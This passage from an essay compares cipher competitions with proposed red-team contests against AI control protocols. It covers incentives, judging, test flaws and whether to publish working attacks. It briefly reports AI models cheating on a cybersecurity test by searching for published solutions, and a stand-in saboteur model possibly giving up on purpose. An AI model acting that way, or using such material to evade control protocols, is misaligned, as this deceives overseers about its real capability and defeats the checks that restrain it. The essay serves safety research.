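A stand-in model has more suitable abilities, but it is hard to know whether it is really trying, as Claude Mythos Preview's first attempt on AES showed. A model told to play a saboteur could also give up early, which would make a protocol look safer than it is. The stand-in may also be weaker than the models the protocol will have to restrain.

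Cryptographers faced a milder version of this problem. In the AES competition, public researchers stood in for the NSA, which had been ahead of them before. Cryptographers therefore took successful attacks much more seriously than failed ones, and the same approach makes sense here. If a group of students can defeat a protocol in a week, a capable AI system very likely could too. But when students fail, designers still need another reason to think a stronger attacker would fail. For ciphers, that reason was usually a large security margin. Control researchers have no equally good way to measure a protocol's margin, though testing it against increasingly strong attackers may eventually provide one.

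Motivating the red teams is easier. Cadenza Labs and its partners promised each team a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 in computing once they had accepted its proposal, and another $15,000 if it delivered the agreed work. The payment did not depend on whether the lies fooled any detector, so a team could try something difficult that might not work. Few AI company bounties give outsiders that freedom.

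### Years of attack on a system that lasts months

In Bernstein's model, even a three-year competition leaves some chance that a surviving cipher is breakable. No developer will leave an AI model unchanged for three years so that outsiders can study its control protocol.

Competition organisers in machine learning dispute that short deadlines exclude much of value. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), staff of the contest host Kaggle, make the clearest case in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that combining many teams' submissions hardly ever improves on the best ones, so the contests seem to extract nearly all the useful information in the data.

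That is good evidence about contests in which everyone tries to predict the same data a little more accurately, but much weaker evidence about attacks, where one unusual idea can matter more than all the others combined. Combining every attack on SIKE published by 2021 would not have broken the scheme, but a new attack broke it a year later.

A better reason to think that short contests could work is that attackers keep what they have learned. OpenAI's o3 model joined the 2025 agent competition late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already spent weeks practising on the other models. This makes the models harder to compare, but it also suggests that experience with one model helps against the next. Attackers who had a series of short periods to attack successive versions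 of a protocol might therefore build up some of the knowledge that cryptanalysts gained from studying one cipher for years. Nobody has tried this with control protocols, and it would work only if the same skilled people kept coming back.

### Who could judge

An organiser could draw on several public bodies that have the independence a judge needs. Experts from the British and American AI institutes judged the 2025 agent competition, according to Gray Swan. NIST has evaluated commercial face-recognition programs for many years. Its *GenAI Text Challenge* sets programs that write text against programs that try to detect it.

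However, a judge of control protocols would have a harder job than NIST had with AES. Anyone can check an attack that recovers a key by rerunning it. Deciding whether an AI system's action would have caused serious harm, or whether a human reviewer would have noticed it, takes judgement, and the best evidence may be in the developer's records.

The judge also has to check that contestants have beaten the defence rather than exploited a flaw in the test. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest to find artificial signals hidden in real recordings from a radio telescope. The organisers had carefully matched the averages of the two kinds of data, but their software stored the artificial signals with slightly less numerical precision, which was enough to identify them. Many contests built by competent people have had such faults, and contestants tend to find them because anything that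 raises a score is worth money. An attacker who exploits a fault in a simulated workplace may have discovered nothing about the protocol.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, warn that a firm that designs a test, runs it and sells advice to the companies it tests may come to favour its clients, perhaps unintentionally. They rate NIST's face-recognition tests higher on trust than a private company's rankings, mainly because NIST is neutral. But a neutral judge also needs expertise, which NIST lacked for Dual EC, and most people who understand control protocols currently work for or with AI companies.

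### Publishing when the adversary can read

A language model learns from text, much of it from the internet, so a future model may learn from published attacks on the protocol meant to restrain it. This is probably the biggest difference from a cipher competition, where publishing an attack does not change the cipher.

Researchers who test AI systems already have a related problem, because models that have seen a test in training get scores they don't deserve. Truong and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming problems from a well-known website and none of ten recent ones. Sculley and colleagues found that every major language model they tried knew the contents of Kaggle's standard datasets in detail. Models can also find answers during a test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that models taking a cybersecurity test searched the internet for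 published solutions.

Sculley and colleagues respond with a strict rule, which is to treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over the internet. No published test can then stay reliable, so they would give up exact repetition of old tests and keep producing new ones. They see competitions as the best source, since thousands of teams can face a new task at the same moment. One contest they describe, the Konwinski Prize, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems that people have reported in the meantime. (Kaggle belongs to Google and makes its living from competitions, so its staff are not neutral about their value.)

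Truong and colleagues want the test's design to be public, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so, while the questions and answers stay private. Similarly, the publisher of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST also publishes the results of its face-recognition tests but keeps the images secret, often even after a test has ended.

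The equivalent for a control protocol would be to publish the protocol, the claims about it, and the number and general kinds of attack, but keep the working attacks private. In the lie-detection contest, red teams had to keep their collections of lies private until it was over. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) then gave the detecting teams access to the models. EleutherAI, a research group that competed against 18 other teams, has since published a long account of its methods. So a contest can keep attacks secret while it runs and still be fairly open afterwards.

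The comparison with exams has limits because a leaked attack could help a model do harm, whereas a leaked exam question only spoils a measurement and can be replaced. As with jailbreaks, other developers may still have the flaw it exploits after one has repaired it. But keeping attacks private makes the results hard for outsiders to check, as with Gray Swan's partial release.

Publishing a control protocol is easier to defend than publishing attacks that defeat it. If a protocol works only as long as the AI system has never read about it, it violates Kerckhoffs's principle, and its designers should want to know that before they rely on it. They could test for this by giving the attacking model the full description. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require them to publish working attacks as well. A strong enough model may find those attacks by itself, in which case keeping them private only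 delays the model, but the delay is still useful if the developer repairs the protocol in the meantime.
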